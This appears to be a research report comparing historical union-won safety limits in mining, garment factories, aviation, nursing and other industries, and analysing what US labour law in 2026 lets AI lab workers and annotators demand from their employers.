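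Tens of thousands of union representatives in Sweden have the power to stop work. In a report to the government, the Swedish Work Environment Authority (2024) listed 24,787 representatives from unions in TCO, a white-collar confederation, and 14,164 from LO unions who had answered a survey. The true total is higher because the LO figure omits those who did not reply. Swedish industry has operated under this arrangement for about half a century, which is some evidence that workers would not use a stop-work right to make production impossible.

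The number of injuries it prevents is much harder to estimate. A count of stops would miss employers who repaired a machine because they expected a stop. The share of stops that inspectors uphold is also ambiguous, because a high share could mean either that representatives judge danger well or that they stop work only in the most obvious cases.

### Bangladesh: a contract with the customer

In Bangladesh, global unions bargained with the customers of garment factories. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. The factories had no unions through which the workers could have refused together to go in.

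Bangladeshi garment factories supplied international clothing brands, much as an annotation vendor supplies an AI lab. A single factory that spent heavily on repairs risked losing orders to a cheaper one. In May 2013 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed a five-year contract with clothing brands, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The companies promised to require inspections and repairs at their suppliers, to stop buying from any supplier that refused, and to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. The Accord also recognised workers' right to refuse unsafe work.

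If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take the dispute to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Either side could then appeal the committee's decision to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. The Accord therefore met the first three tests of a binding limit while it lasted.

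The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers over its first five years. Its engineers found tens of thousands of hazards, including overloaded floors, locked exits and missing fire doors. When the first agreement expired in 2018, the factories had corrected about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the initial inspections, although many repairs were late. Suppliers that would not cooperate lost the right to sell to any signatory.

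The unions used the arbitration clause twice, bringing claims against two brands in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the companies had failed to make their suppliers repair factories on time or to help make the repairs affordable. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that the claims could proceed, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories. That averages about $13,000 a factory, which is little for a building that needs new columns. But other signatories had now seen that the promise could cost them money.

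The number of lives the Accord saved is harder to estimate. No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has struck Bangladesh's export garment factories since, but such disasters were rare before, so their absence is only moderate evidence that the Accord prevented any. A rival programme set up by mostly North American companies, without union signatories, also reported high rates of repair, so the threat of lost orders may have prompted many of the repairs in both programmes. The Accord's reach also depended on its wording. Its inspections did not include boilers until after a 2017 boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory it covered.

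It was also a temporary agreement in a country whose factory owners wanted it to end. Brands and unions signed a successor in June 2017, which took effect when the first agreement expired in 2018. But after a long dispute in the Bangladeshi courts, a new national body with factory owners, brands and unions on its board took over the inspections in 2020. The global unions kept their enforceable contract with the brands through further agreements in 2021 and 2023, and extended the system to Pakistan.

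### What the successes had in common

An outsider could check most of these dangers. An inspector can measure gas or dust in a mine and calculate the load on a concrete floor. Black lung develops out of sight but shows on an X-ray, and West Virginia miners had watched it disable their relatives. Objective evidence makes a safety clause easier to write and a worker's decision to stop easier to defend, although Centralia had many documented violations and nobody stopped the work.

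The workers who faced the danger also had strong reasons to keep pressing for protection. Shell's strikers stayed out for more than four months on picket pay of $25 a week, according to Weisberg and Erlandson. But they also needed wages, and many wanted to end the strike before the union had won. Content moderators, who also face the danger themselves, are in a similar position. An engineer who objects to a military contract, by contrast, has to persuade colleagues to lose pay for the safety of strangers.

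Someone also had to be able to interrupt the work or the income it produced. The miners' committees and the Swedish representatives can halt a task directly. In Bangladesh, brands could withdraw their orders, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it failed to use that threat. Shell kept producing through the strike and conceded only advisory committees.

Gains written into law lasted longer and covered more workers. The 1969 act protected miners whether or not they had a union, and when a contract expires, a Swedish employer cannot bargain away the stop-work right. The Accord's unions had no such statute, so they had to negotiate repeatedly to keep what they had won. The miners' union had called for better safety in its first constitution, in 1890, but Congress was slow to act until many people had died. It passed the 1952 law seven months after the Orient disaster and the 1969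 law thirteen months after the one at Farmington.

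## Have unions limited dangers to the public?

The miners, refinery workers and garment workers who won safety limits were mostly protecting themselves. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, nearly all of the victims would be people who had never worked at a lab, so the closer precedents are cases where unions restrained an employer to protect passengers, patients, neighbours or strangers abroad. In some of these cases the workers were also at risk, as pilots are in a crash, but a mechanic in Scotland who services a fighter jet for a foreign dictator is in no danger from it.

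### Pilots: a safety limit from a pay dispute

In 1931 the American Commerce Department capped pilots' flying time at 110 hours a month. The airlines wanted 140. David Behncke, who founded the Air Line Pilots Association that year, wanted 85, according to Freeze's *ALPA Fights Pilot Fatigue*, a history the union published.

Behncke won the 85-hour limit through a dispute over pay. Airlines had long paid mail pilots partly by the mile, so pilots earned more as aircraft got faster. In September 1933 the five largest carriers announced that they would pay by the hour, and the union threatened a national strike. The labour secretary arranged a truce, and the National Labor Board, a federal body that settled industrial disputes, took the case. Cohen (2000), in *David L. Behncke, The Airline Pilots, and the New Deal*, describes the board's ruling of May 1934, Decision 83, as a compromise that combined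 hourly and mileage pay. The ruling also limited pilots to 85 flying hours a month.

For at least thirty days no airline obeyed it, and the board made no effort to enforce it. In June 1934 the union's lobbyists got Congress to write Decision 83 into the Air Mail Act. President Roosevelt had cancelled the airlines' mail contracts that February, after a Senate investigation found fraud, and ordered the Army to fly the mail. Five Army pilots were dead by the end of the first week. The deaths persuaded Roosevelt and leading senators that protecting airline pilots was a matter of public safety, and the airlines, which wanted their contracts back, were in a weak position to object.

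The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 made Decision 83 compulsory for all regulated airlines and let pilots bargain only for something better. Two or three carriers still broke the decision. One way they did this was to negotiate a cheaper deal with their pilots and cite the act's clause on collective bargaining as permission. The pilots' union had about 1,000 members at the time. It could threaten to strike, but Behncke himself told a senator that anyone who stopped the mail risked prison, so much of the union's power came from its friends in Congress.

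The U.S. Code's *Labor-Management Provisions* still require airlines to keep pilots' maximum hours in line with Decision 83. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, also limits passenger pilots to 100 hours in any 28 days and 1,000 in any 365, according to the eCFR's *Cumulative limitations*. The annual limit averages about 83 hours a month, close to Behncke's number.

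The FAA limits have a large exception for pilots who fly only cargo. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed fifty people, Congress told the FAA to base its rules on the science of fatigue. Randy Babbitt, who ran the agency when it began the work, was a former president of the pilots' union, and seven of the union's pilots sat on the advisory committee. Even so, the rule that the FAA published in January 2012 left out cargo pilots. AVweb's *FAA Affirms Cargo Airlines Exempt From Safety Rule* reported the agency's later estimate that including them would cost $452 million and bring benefits of only about $10 million. The Independent Pilots Association, the union at the cargo airline UPS, sued but lost in March 2016, when the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016) that the FAA could reasonably consider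 cost.

Cargo pilots face the same danger as their colleagues on passenger flights, but they have not been able to get the same rest rule because their planes carry very few people, which makes the estimated number of lives saved small. "A tired pilot is a tired pilot," said Deborah Hersman, who chaired the federal board that investigates crashes. The pilots' union objects that the FAA counted the crew, the aircraft and its contents but ignored anyone the plane might hit. Cargo pilots were still campaigning against their exclusion from the rule in 2026, according to the Independent Pilots Association's *One Level of Safety*.

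### Nurses: ratios by law

Nurses share less of the danger to the people in their care than pilots do. A nurse with too many patients may become exhausted or hurt her back, but her patients may die.

In 1999, after a long campaign by the California Nurses Association, California became the first American state to require minimum numbers of nurses throughout its hospitals. Regulators wrote the ratios, which took effect in 2004. An intensive care nurse may have at most two patients. On general medical and surgical wards, the limit was six, falling to five in 2005. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger tried to postpone the more expensive five-patient limit, but the union took him to court and won. The state had no dedicated fines for breaking the ratios until a 2019 law set penalties of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones.

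It is hard to establish whether California's nurse staffing law saved patients. Aiken and colleagues, in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010), surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006 and matched their answers to records of patient deaths. Californian nurses on medical and surgical wards had about two fewer patients each than nurses in the other two states. The researchers estimated that if those states had matched California's surgical staffing, New Jersey would have had 13.9 per cent fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6 per cent fewer. However, they surveyed nurses only once, after the law had taken effect. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better surgeons or equipment, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

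Cook and colleagues (2012) used a better design for judging the law itself, comparing Californian hospitals that had to hire nurses to comply with those that already had enough. The law improved staffing at the first group, but patient outcomes there did not improve more than at the other hospitals. The extra nurses may have made little difference, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect a modest one.

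The most persuasive evidence comes from Queensland, Australia, where the nurses' union also campaigned for ratios. From 2016 the state required 27 public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others before the change and two years later, using the records of roughly 490,000 patients. At the 27 hospitals, the adjusted odds of dying within thirty days fell by 11 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 16 per cent). At the others they rose by 7 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The government did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences could have contributed. Still, the evidence is stronger than for most safety limits that unions have won, and it suggests that ratios probably save lives when they change staffing enough.

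### Nurses: ratios by contract

Nurses at the Mount Sinai and Montefiore hospitals in New York City won nurse-to-patient ratios in their collective agreements after a three-day strike in January 2023. They could enforce the ratios through fast arbitration, with possible financial penalties, according to the New York State Nurses Association's *Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai Ratify Contracts*.

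They used it within months. The contract allowed no more than two babies per nurse in Mount Sinai's neonatal intensive care unit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Historic ruling orders Mount Sinai to pay 127k fine for understaffing NICU* reported that an arbitrator found the unit had routinely been short by as many as six nurses between January and April. He awarded up to 150 nurses a total of $127,057 for 65 understaffed shifts, according to National Nurses United's *Mount Sinai RNs blaze trail to better staffing enforcement*.

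That comes to about $1,950 a shift, very roughly what two or three New York nurses earn in twelve hours. An award of that size takes back much of what a hospital saves by leaving posts empty, but it does not make breaking the ratio much more expensive than keeping it. The emergency department at Mount Sinai Morningside is a discouraging example. NYSNA's *Sinai Slammed With More Than $2 Million in Penalties* reports that an arbitrator found it understaffed in June 2023, and that a second award, of nearly $934,000, followed in February 2024 after a finding that staffing had not improved in the previous six months.

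The money also goes to the nurses. A baby's parents get none of it and cannot file a grievance, because they are not party to the agreement. The arrangement protects patients only if nurses keep careful records and their union pursues the cases, which can be slow. *NewYork-Presbyterian Hit With $400K Penalty After 600+ Staffing Violations* reported that in February 2026 an arbitrator ordered the hospital to pay nearly $400,000 for more than 600 violations in a children's intensive care unit. The latest violation was in May 2024, and many of the children had presumably gone home long before the order. The hospital was reportedly appealing in federal court.

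By then the contracts had expired, and more than 14,000 nurses at the three hospital systems had gone on strike on 12 January 2026. Some stayed out for about six weeks. The dispute was partly over enforcement of the ratios, which the union says it stopped the hospitals from weakening (AJMC, 2026). California's nurses do not have to strike every three years to keep their ratios, because state law sets them.

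### The green bans

In the early 1970s a Sydney union, the New South Wales Builders Labourers' Federation, began to refuse work on projects that it thought would harm the city. Its members dug foundations, poured concrete and demolished old buildings. They were among the least skilled people on a site, but little could be built without them.

Their first green ban, in June 1971, protected Kelly's Bush, a patch of harbourside bushland where a developer planned to build houses, according to the National Museum of Australia's *First green bans*. Local women who had already tried petitions and appeals to politicians asked the union for help. When the developer threatened to use non-union labour, workers on one of its office blocks in North Sydney voted to leave that building unfinished if anyone touched the bush. The developer could perhaps have found someone else to clear the trees, but it had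 much more money invested in the offices.

*Green Bans in Australia* (2010), a summary by the socialist group Workers' Liberty, puts the number of bans that followed at around fifty. They held up building work worth an estimated $3 billion. They protected parkland, historic buildings and inner-city housing in the way of expressways. Some of that housing was the kind labourers rented, but Kelly's Bush was in a prosperous suburb and of little use to most of them.

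The union could keep this up partly because Sydney was in a building boom. A labourer who refused one job could usually find another, so a ban might cost the developer a great deal and the labourer nothing. That changed as the boom ended. The bans ended when the union's federal leadership took over the state branch in 1974–75, according to the Commons Library's *Green Bans Timeline*. An interviewer for Workers' Liberty gave employers more of the responsibility, saying that their group, the Master Builders Association, broke up the branch with the active support of Norm Gallagher, the union's national secretary. The two accounts are compatible, because employers who could not defeat the branch's leaders themselves found a rival within the union who could.

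*Green Bans*, on the site Reason in Revolt, credits the bans with better environmental law and planning. New South Wales passed a heritage law in 1977 and a planning law in 1979 that gave the public more say, though a new state government and a growing environmental movement also contributed. The government bought Kelly's Bush in 1983 and kept it as public land. The ban there had ended about eight years earlier, but it had delayed development until someone with legal authority was willing to stop it permanently.

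### Engines for the Chilean air force

In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew the elected government, and the air force bombed the presidential palace with British-made Hawker Hunter jets. By then, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018), the Rolls-Royce factory at East Kilbride in Scotland was the only plant in the world that serviced the jets' engines. A few days after the coup, its workers passed a motion condemning the new regime, as many other British trade unionists did.

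The motion might have had no further effect without Bob Fulton, an engine inspector. The following spring, he read the paperwork for four engines that had arrived from Chile for overhaul, according to the IAMAW's *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*. Fulton refused to pass them. The union at the plant made his refusal official within hours, and nobody touched the engines for four years.

According to Workers' Liberty, a Scottish court ruled that the engines belonged to Chile and that workers who continued to obstruct their return could go to jail. Workers' Liberty also says that the Labour government wanted the work done and that the national executive of the workers' union told them to do it. The workers still refused, but somebody drove the engines away before dawn one day in August 1978.

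The boycott clearly denied the Chilean regime something it wanted, but estimates of its effect differ. The claim in the title of *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) comes from Felipe Bustos Sierra, an admirer of the boycott who made a film about it. Jacobin says the boycott grounded most of the air force. The workers didn't know for decades whether they had made any difference. A Hunter has one engine, so four missing engines would account directly for only four aircraft. The larger claims depend on how many other engines fell due for overhaul in those years and whether Chile found parts or mechanics elsewhere.

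The refusal also cost the workers little. They kept servicing other customers' engines and drew their usual wages, so they could afford to continue almost indefinitely. In the formula for the cost of a stoppage, d was practically unlimited. The cost to Rolls-Royce was small too, which may explain why the company tolerated the boycott for so long. Chile bore most of the cost and could not hire another workshop.

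Staff at an AI lab who object to a military customer would find this hard to copy. The engines were heavy and already inside the factory. A lab can give a customer access to a model from any office, or hand over a copy of the weights. Once it has done so, the staff who built the model can withhold only improvements.

### The Lucas plan

Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British aircraft component maker that relied heavily on military orders, wanted to change what the company produced. It was cutting about 5,000 jobs across thirteen sites. A committee of union representatives from all the sites accused managers of lobbying for defence contracts ahead of civilian work, according to Mc Loughlin's *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*.

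In January 1976, after consulting members for about two years, the committee published its own plan for the company. It proposed medical equipment, a hybrid engine for cars and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. Lucas had already explored and dropped some of these products. Admirers invited the committee's members to speak in several countries.

Management rejected the plan out of hand. MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan* recounts that the government and the national unions could not put enough pressure on the company to change its mind, and that Lucas never carried the plan out. Some trade unions attacked the plan. It did not stop any weapons work.

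The committee had shown that it could help win a pay dispute. It had earlier coordinated support for a pay strike at the company's Burnley site, after which managers who had said they wouldn't pay a penny more gave in. But a pay rise leaves managers in charge of the business, whereas the plan would have taken away their control over what the business was for. Managers will usually put up with a much longer strike to keep that control. The timing was also bad, because the company was already trying to cut jobs and so had less to fear from losing workers.

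The Lucas workers also could not carry out their plan by themselves. They would have needed the company's factories, money and sales staff to build a road-rail bus, whereas the Scottish engineers only had to leave four engines alone.

### Which limits lasted?

| Limit | Were the workers in danger too? | Did a statute adopt it? | How long did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' flying hours | Yes | Yes, in 1934 and 1938 | Still in the statute |
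| California's nurse ratios | Partly | Yes, in 1999 | Since 2004 |
| New York's contract ratios | Partly | No | Since 2023, through one renewal |
| Green bans | Rarely | Some of their aims, afterwards | About four years |
| Refusal to service Chilean engines | No | No | About four years |
| Lucas plan | No | No | Never began |

The limits still in force are the ones where workers shared at least some of the danger, and the two oldest are also statutes. Six cases, which writers remember partly because they are dramatic, can't prove much, but they give some reason to think that statute matters more than shared danger. New York's nurses share as much of their patients' danger as California's do, but they had to strike to keep their ratios. Cargo pilots are in as much danger as any pilot, but the FAA left them out of its limits. Kelly's Bush outlasted the union branch that saved it, because a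 government bought the land.

Shared danger may matter mainly because it helps unions get the statute. Behncke, a pilot himself, could tell Congress what tired pilots do, and nobody could easily accuse him of meddling in other people's affairs. Shared danger also gives members a reason to keep paying for lobbyists and lawyers between disasters. But self-interest makes a union's motives easier to question. The pilots' cap came attached to a pay formula, and a hospital can always tell the public that nurses want ratios because ratios create jobs for nurses.

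The two solidarity campaigns lost because only the workers' own refusal enforced the limits. Both campaigns lasted longer than many collective agreements, and the workers did not get bored or change their minds. But when the federal union replaced the Sydney leadership, and when the engines left East Kilbride, the workers had no contract clause to cite and no arbitrator to hear their case.

An engineer who refuses to help an army select targets is in much the same position as Bob Fulton. A researcher who thinks that an AI system could escape control and kill people everywhere is closer to a pilot, because she would expect to be among the dead. But pilots in 1934 already agreed that planes crash, while AI researchers disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and those who think it improbable will not feel that they share a danger. Congress acted on pilots' working hours following deaths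 in 1934 and again following the crash in 2009. Lab staff who want a limit to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened have no past deaths to cite as evidence.

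## What does American labour law let AI workers demand?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to organise, to bargain with their employer as a group and to strike. Congress wrote it to deal with disputes over pay, hours and working conditions, so it helps workers far more with dangers to themselves than with dangers to the public. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, enforces the Act. The Board's general counsel decides which complaints to prosecute, up to five members rule on the cases, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court.

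### Who counts as an employee

The National Labor Relations Act's definition of an employee excludes independent contractors and supervisors. An annotator who registers on a platform, chooses her own tasks and works for several vendors will often be a contractor. To decide, the National Labor Relations Board considers who controls how she works, who supplies the equipment and whether she could build a business of her own, as well as the label in her contract. If she is a contractor, the vendor can drop her for organising without breaking the Act. The Act also generally doesn't cover annotators in Kenya or the Philippines.

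Some states have started to fill this gap for another group of contractors. California certified a union to bargain for all its rideshare drivers after finding that at least 30 per cent of active drivers had authorised it, according to Mondaq's *Top Five Labor Law Developments For August 2026* (2026). Illinois and Massachusetts have created similar schemes. All three schemes cover only drivers, so annotators would need a new law.

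Most lab staff are employees, but senior staff can lose that status if they count as supervisors. The U.S. Code defines a supervisor as someone with the authority to hire, discipline, reward, assign or responsibly direct other employees, using independent judgement. In Oakwood Healthcare, a 2006 decision, the National Labor Relations Board indicated that spending as little as 10 to 15 per cent of one's time on such duties can be enough. A research lead who mostly writes code but decides each Monday what five colleagues will do may therefore have no protection.

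The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make a company's policies and put them into effect. It confirmed in *Bell Aerospace* (1974) that the Act covers none of them, and in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) it applied the exclusion to professors. The university had refused to bargain with the union its faculty elected. The Court sided with the university by five votes to four because the professors in effect decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit. Professionals such as engineers who lead a project team remain employees under the Act, however, if their decisions are a normal part of the work that managers give them.

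By that reasoning, a researcher who designs experiments for an assigned project is probably an employee, while one who sits on the committee that decides which models to train or release may not be. This is an inference, since no Board ruling appears to have decided the question for a frontier lab. If a safety campaign won staff a real vote over releases, those staff might lose the Act's protection.

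People who work for a vendor, such as moderators at an outsourcing firm, usually have rights only against the vendor. A lab or platform has to bargain with them only if it is their joint employer. In February 2026, the National Labor Relations Board formally reinstated its 2020 joint-employer rule (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule*, 2026). Under that rule, a client is a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of employment (HR Law Watch, *NLRB Formally Withdraws Biden-Era Joint Employer Standard*, 2026). A platform that draws up individual moderators' shifts might meet that test, but one that only sets an accuracy target for a batch of videos probably does not. In March 2026, a large union was challenging the rule in a federal appeals court (James and Blakely, *NLRB Withdraws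 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*, 2026).

### Protection without a union

Employees have a right to act together over their working conditions "with or without a union", in the NLRB's words. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and employers may not punish people for it. In January 1959 a Baltimore company fired seven workers who had walked out of its bitterly cold machine shop. They had no union and had made no specific demand before they left. The Supreme Court ruled in Washington Aluminum (1962) that the firings were illegal.

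American labour law can protect workers' collective action even when it is aimed at someone other than their employer. In Eastex (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union provision in the Texas constitution. Lab staff could rely on this case if they lobbied for a law on their own working conditions. But the Court warned that some activity could be too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected.

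In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline to report excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board held that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect the call because the nurses had acted out of concern for the residents rather than over their own working conditions. Workers can therefore walk out together if their own workplace is too cold, but they may need another law to protect them if they report that their patients are too hot.

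Public criticism of a product is riskier still. During a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that called its programmes second-rate but did not mention the dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld their firing for disloyalty. An engineer who publicly calls her employer's model dangerous, without connecting this to her own job, faces a similar risk.

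So the Act protects moderators who complain together about nightmares, while engineers who object to a military contract for the sake of people abroad are in much the same position as the nurses. Many complaints at an AI lab would fall between these two cases. Suppose safety testers protest that a rushed schedule keeps them at work every weekend and leaves serious faults undiscovered. Weekend work is a working condition, so the Act should protect the protest even though the testers also care about the faults.

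This protection may become narrower. A lone employee may be protected if she raises a group concern, and in Miller Plastic (2023) the Board took a generous view of when she does. The general counsel plans to ask the Board to revisit that decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). In September 2026 the Board made it easier to discipline people for misconduct during otherwise protected activity. Employers can now do so by showing that they would have taken the same action without the protected activity, as National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026) explains. If a lab can prove that it dismisses everyone who copies a confidential file, an organiser who copied one will struggle to get her job back.

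### What the company must negotiate

An employer is legally required to bargain with a union only if it represents a majority of the bargaining unit. Pay, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment" are mandatory subjects, which both sides must discuss in good faith. Other lawful matters are permissive subjects, which either side may raise and the other may refuse to discuss.

The distinction between mandatory and permissive subjects of bargaining comes from Borg-Warner (1958). The company would not sign any agreement unless the union promised to let employees vote on the employer's last offer before a strike. The Supreme Court held that the clause concerned relations between the union and its members, so the company could propose it but could not refuse to sign an agreement without it. Likewise, a union breaks its own duty to bargain if it strikes to force a permissive demand into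 the contract.

Even on a mandatory subject of bargaining, the employer only has to negotiate. The National Labor Relations Board cannot order it to accept a proposal, and after a genuine deadlock the employer may impose its final offer. The duty to negotiate also requires the employer to give the union relevant information and to wait before making changes, but the union still needs leverage to get a clause into the contract.

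Employers must bargain over health and safety rules for their employees. They must bargain over matters that mainly concern other people only if those matters "vitally affect" the terms on which current employees work. The Supreme Court set this stricter test in Pittsburgh Plate Glass (1971), a dispute over retired workers' health insurance. A danger to the public would often fail the test.

The closest disputes over what employers must bargain about have involved business decisions that eliminate jobs. Fibreboard, a manufacturer, replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor to save money. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first, because the same work continued in the same plant and a union could negotiate over labour costs. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote that companies need not bargain over decisions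 "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as how to invest their capital.

His view largely prevailed in First National Maintenance (1981). A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed its workers there. The Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over such a decision, because the benefit of bargaining would not outweigh the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects, usually matters such as severance pay and the order of dismissals. A union has little power at that stage because the company has already made its decision.

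If a lab automated its research by using a model to do its engineers' existing work more cheaply, the engineers could cite Fibreboard. The lab would reply that it was changing what it could build and how fast, which is closer to First National Maintenance. No court or Board decision has settled which case applies to modern AI.

### Refusals and strikes

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 lets employees stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace, and the law does not treat this as a strike. This protection matters most to workers whose contract forbids strikes. Coal miners tested the section in 1971, when they refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the airflow that keeps gas from building up. In Gateway Coal (1974), the Supreme Court held that the miners should have taken the dispute to arbitration. Section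 502 required "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormal danger, and an honest fear was not enough.

A federal safety regulation also lets individual employees refuse dangerous work. It applies when a reasonable person would fear death or serious injury, there is no time to get an inspection, and the employee has, where possible, first asked the employer to fix the danger. The employer may not punish the refusal but does not have to pay for the hours lost. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980, in a case about two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory who had refused to step onto an overhead wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death.

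Moderators would have trouble using either rule, or the Swedish stop-work right, because their injuries build up slowly. In 1999 the Board accepted that slow exposure could count under section 502, in a case about workers who made depleted uranium ammunition, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the ruling in 2002. A researcher who feared that a model might escape would have a harder case, since she could not yet show an abnormal danger at her own workplace.

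Employees who stop work over anything less than mortal danger are ordinary strikers. The employer can't fire them for a lawful strike, but since the Mackay Radio case of 1938 it has been able to hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers remain employees and have a right to return when suitable vacancies open, which may take years. If they struck at least partly because the employer had broken the Act, the employer must give them their jobs back when they offer to return.

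The U.S. Code also counts a joint slowdown as a strike, but the law doesn't protect employees who stay on the payroll and deliberately do only part of their work. An American lab could therefore dismiss staff who took part in the kind of covert "research strikes" that some DeepMind union members have discussed. It could probably also dismiss engineers who jointly refused one military project but carried on with their other work, as Bob Fulton and his colleagues did with the Chilean engines.

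### Six demands

The table applies these rules to six things AI workers might ask for. "Protected" means the employer may not punish covered employees for campaigning together by lawful means.

| Demand | Protected? | Must the employer bargain? | How certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on traumatic material | Yes | Yes | Settled in principle |
| Safety-team staffing | Yes, if about workload or jobs | Over workload, yes; over numbers needed to protect the public, probably not | Workload settled; the rest inference |
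| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Yes | Yes, over discipline and appeals | Mostly settled |
| Right to refuse military projects | Probably, if it concerns staff's own assignments | Perhaps over reassignment; not over a ban on military customers | Inference |
| Outside audits | Yes for workplace hazards; doubtful for public risks | The same division | Workplace part mostly settled; the rest inference |
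| Halt to a training run | Doubtful | Almost certainly not, except over effects on staff | Strong inference |

Limits on traumatic material are the easiest case. A vendor must bargain with its moderators' union over a cap on violent footage, just as a factory must bargain over ventilation. But the client often controls the volume of footage and usually has no duty to bargain, and the law on secondary boycotts restricts the union's attempts to pressure the client.

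Protection for people who raise concerns may be the most useful of the six for the public. Unions routinely negotiate clauses that forbid dismissal without good cause and let an arbitrator reinstate the employee. Such a clause could protect an engineer who reports a danger to strangers, even though the Act alone might leave her unprotected, like the nurses at Waters of Orchard Park. Rules on discipline are a mandatory subject of bargaining, whatever the employee was disciplined for. A company might object to a clause that let staff publish confidential research, but it would have to bargain over it.

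Whether a lab must bargain over military work depends largely on how the demand is worded. A clause that let an engineer move to another project without penalty would concern her own assignments, so a union could argue that the lab must bargain over it. The lab would answer that it alone decides who builds which product. It would have a much stronger case against a proposed ban on military customers. First National Maintenance did not have to bargain over dropping a customer, so a lab probably would not have to bargain over keeping one.

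The same division between working conditions and the product applies to staffing and audits. Safety testers can demand more colleagues on the grounds that they work seventy hours a week. If their hours are reasonable but they think the team is too small to find every dangerous ability in a model, their demand is about the product. A union can often bring in an expert to measure noise or fumes, but it would be hard to argue that an audit of whether a model could help a terrorist concerns working conditions.

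Halting a training run is central to what Stewart meant by entrepreneurial control, because it would stop the company from investing its capital as it chose. Staff could argue that the run will produce a model that takes their jobs. That would strengthen their claim to legal protection if they protest, since Eastex covers much more than mandatory subjects of bargaining, but it probably wouldn't oblige the lab to negotiate over the run itself. The lab would have to discuss what happens to the people the model displaces, but terms such as severance pay would not delay the model.

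A lab may still agree to a halt, an audit or a ban, and an arbitrator could then enforce the clause like any other if the agreement gave him that power. But the employer can usually abandon a permissive term the day the agreement ends, while most terms on mandatory subjects stay in force until the two sides reach a new agreement or a deadlock. The clauses that would protect the public therefore get the weakest legal support on the fourth test of a binding limit, which is whether it survives when it becomes expensive.

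### The Board in late 2026

Workers who think an employer has broken the Act generally can't sue. The NLRB describes itself as "the only recourse". Its general counsel can decline to prosecute a charge, and no court can review that decision, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

President Trump fired a member of the Board in January 2025, leaving it with too few members to decide cases for 345 days, until 7 January 2026. Since August it has had three Republicans and one Democrat, which gives the Republicans the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. The Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Truthout's *Dismissals of Unfair Labor Practice Charges Have Surged Under Trump* predicts that this ruling will weaken the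 Board further.

Crystal Carey, the general counsel, used to represent employers. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) listed the precedents she wants the Board to abandon, though she told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. Abandoning several of them would affect a campaign at a lab. The Cemex decision of 2023 requires an employer whose staff claim majority support for a union to recognise it or promptly ask for an election, and Carey wants employers to be free to do neither. She also wants to reverse a decision that stops employers from offering severance agreements with very broad promises of silence. A third change would make it easier for a clause reserving powers to management to end the duty to bargain over a subject. At present the clause must do so clearly and unmistakably, but under the older standard that Carey prefers, a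 general clause giving a lab control of its research might be enough.

The Board is also dismissing more charges. The Center for American Progress' *The NLRB Is Throwing Out Charges* analysed about 41,000 closed cases, excluding those that the charging party had withdrawn. From January 2025 to April 2026, the Board dismissed 34.7 per cent of unions' charges against employers, 14.2 percentage points more than in 2024. It dismissed 67.4 per cent of individual workers' charges against employers, up 10.7 points. The centre is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's labour policy, but its figures come from the Board's records and the pattern held when it included withdrawn cases.

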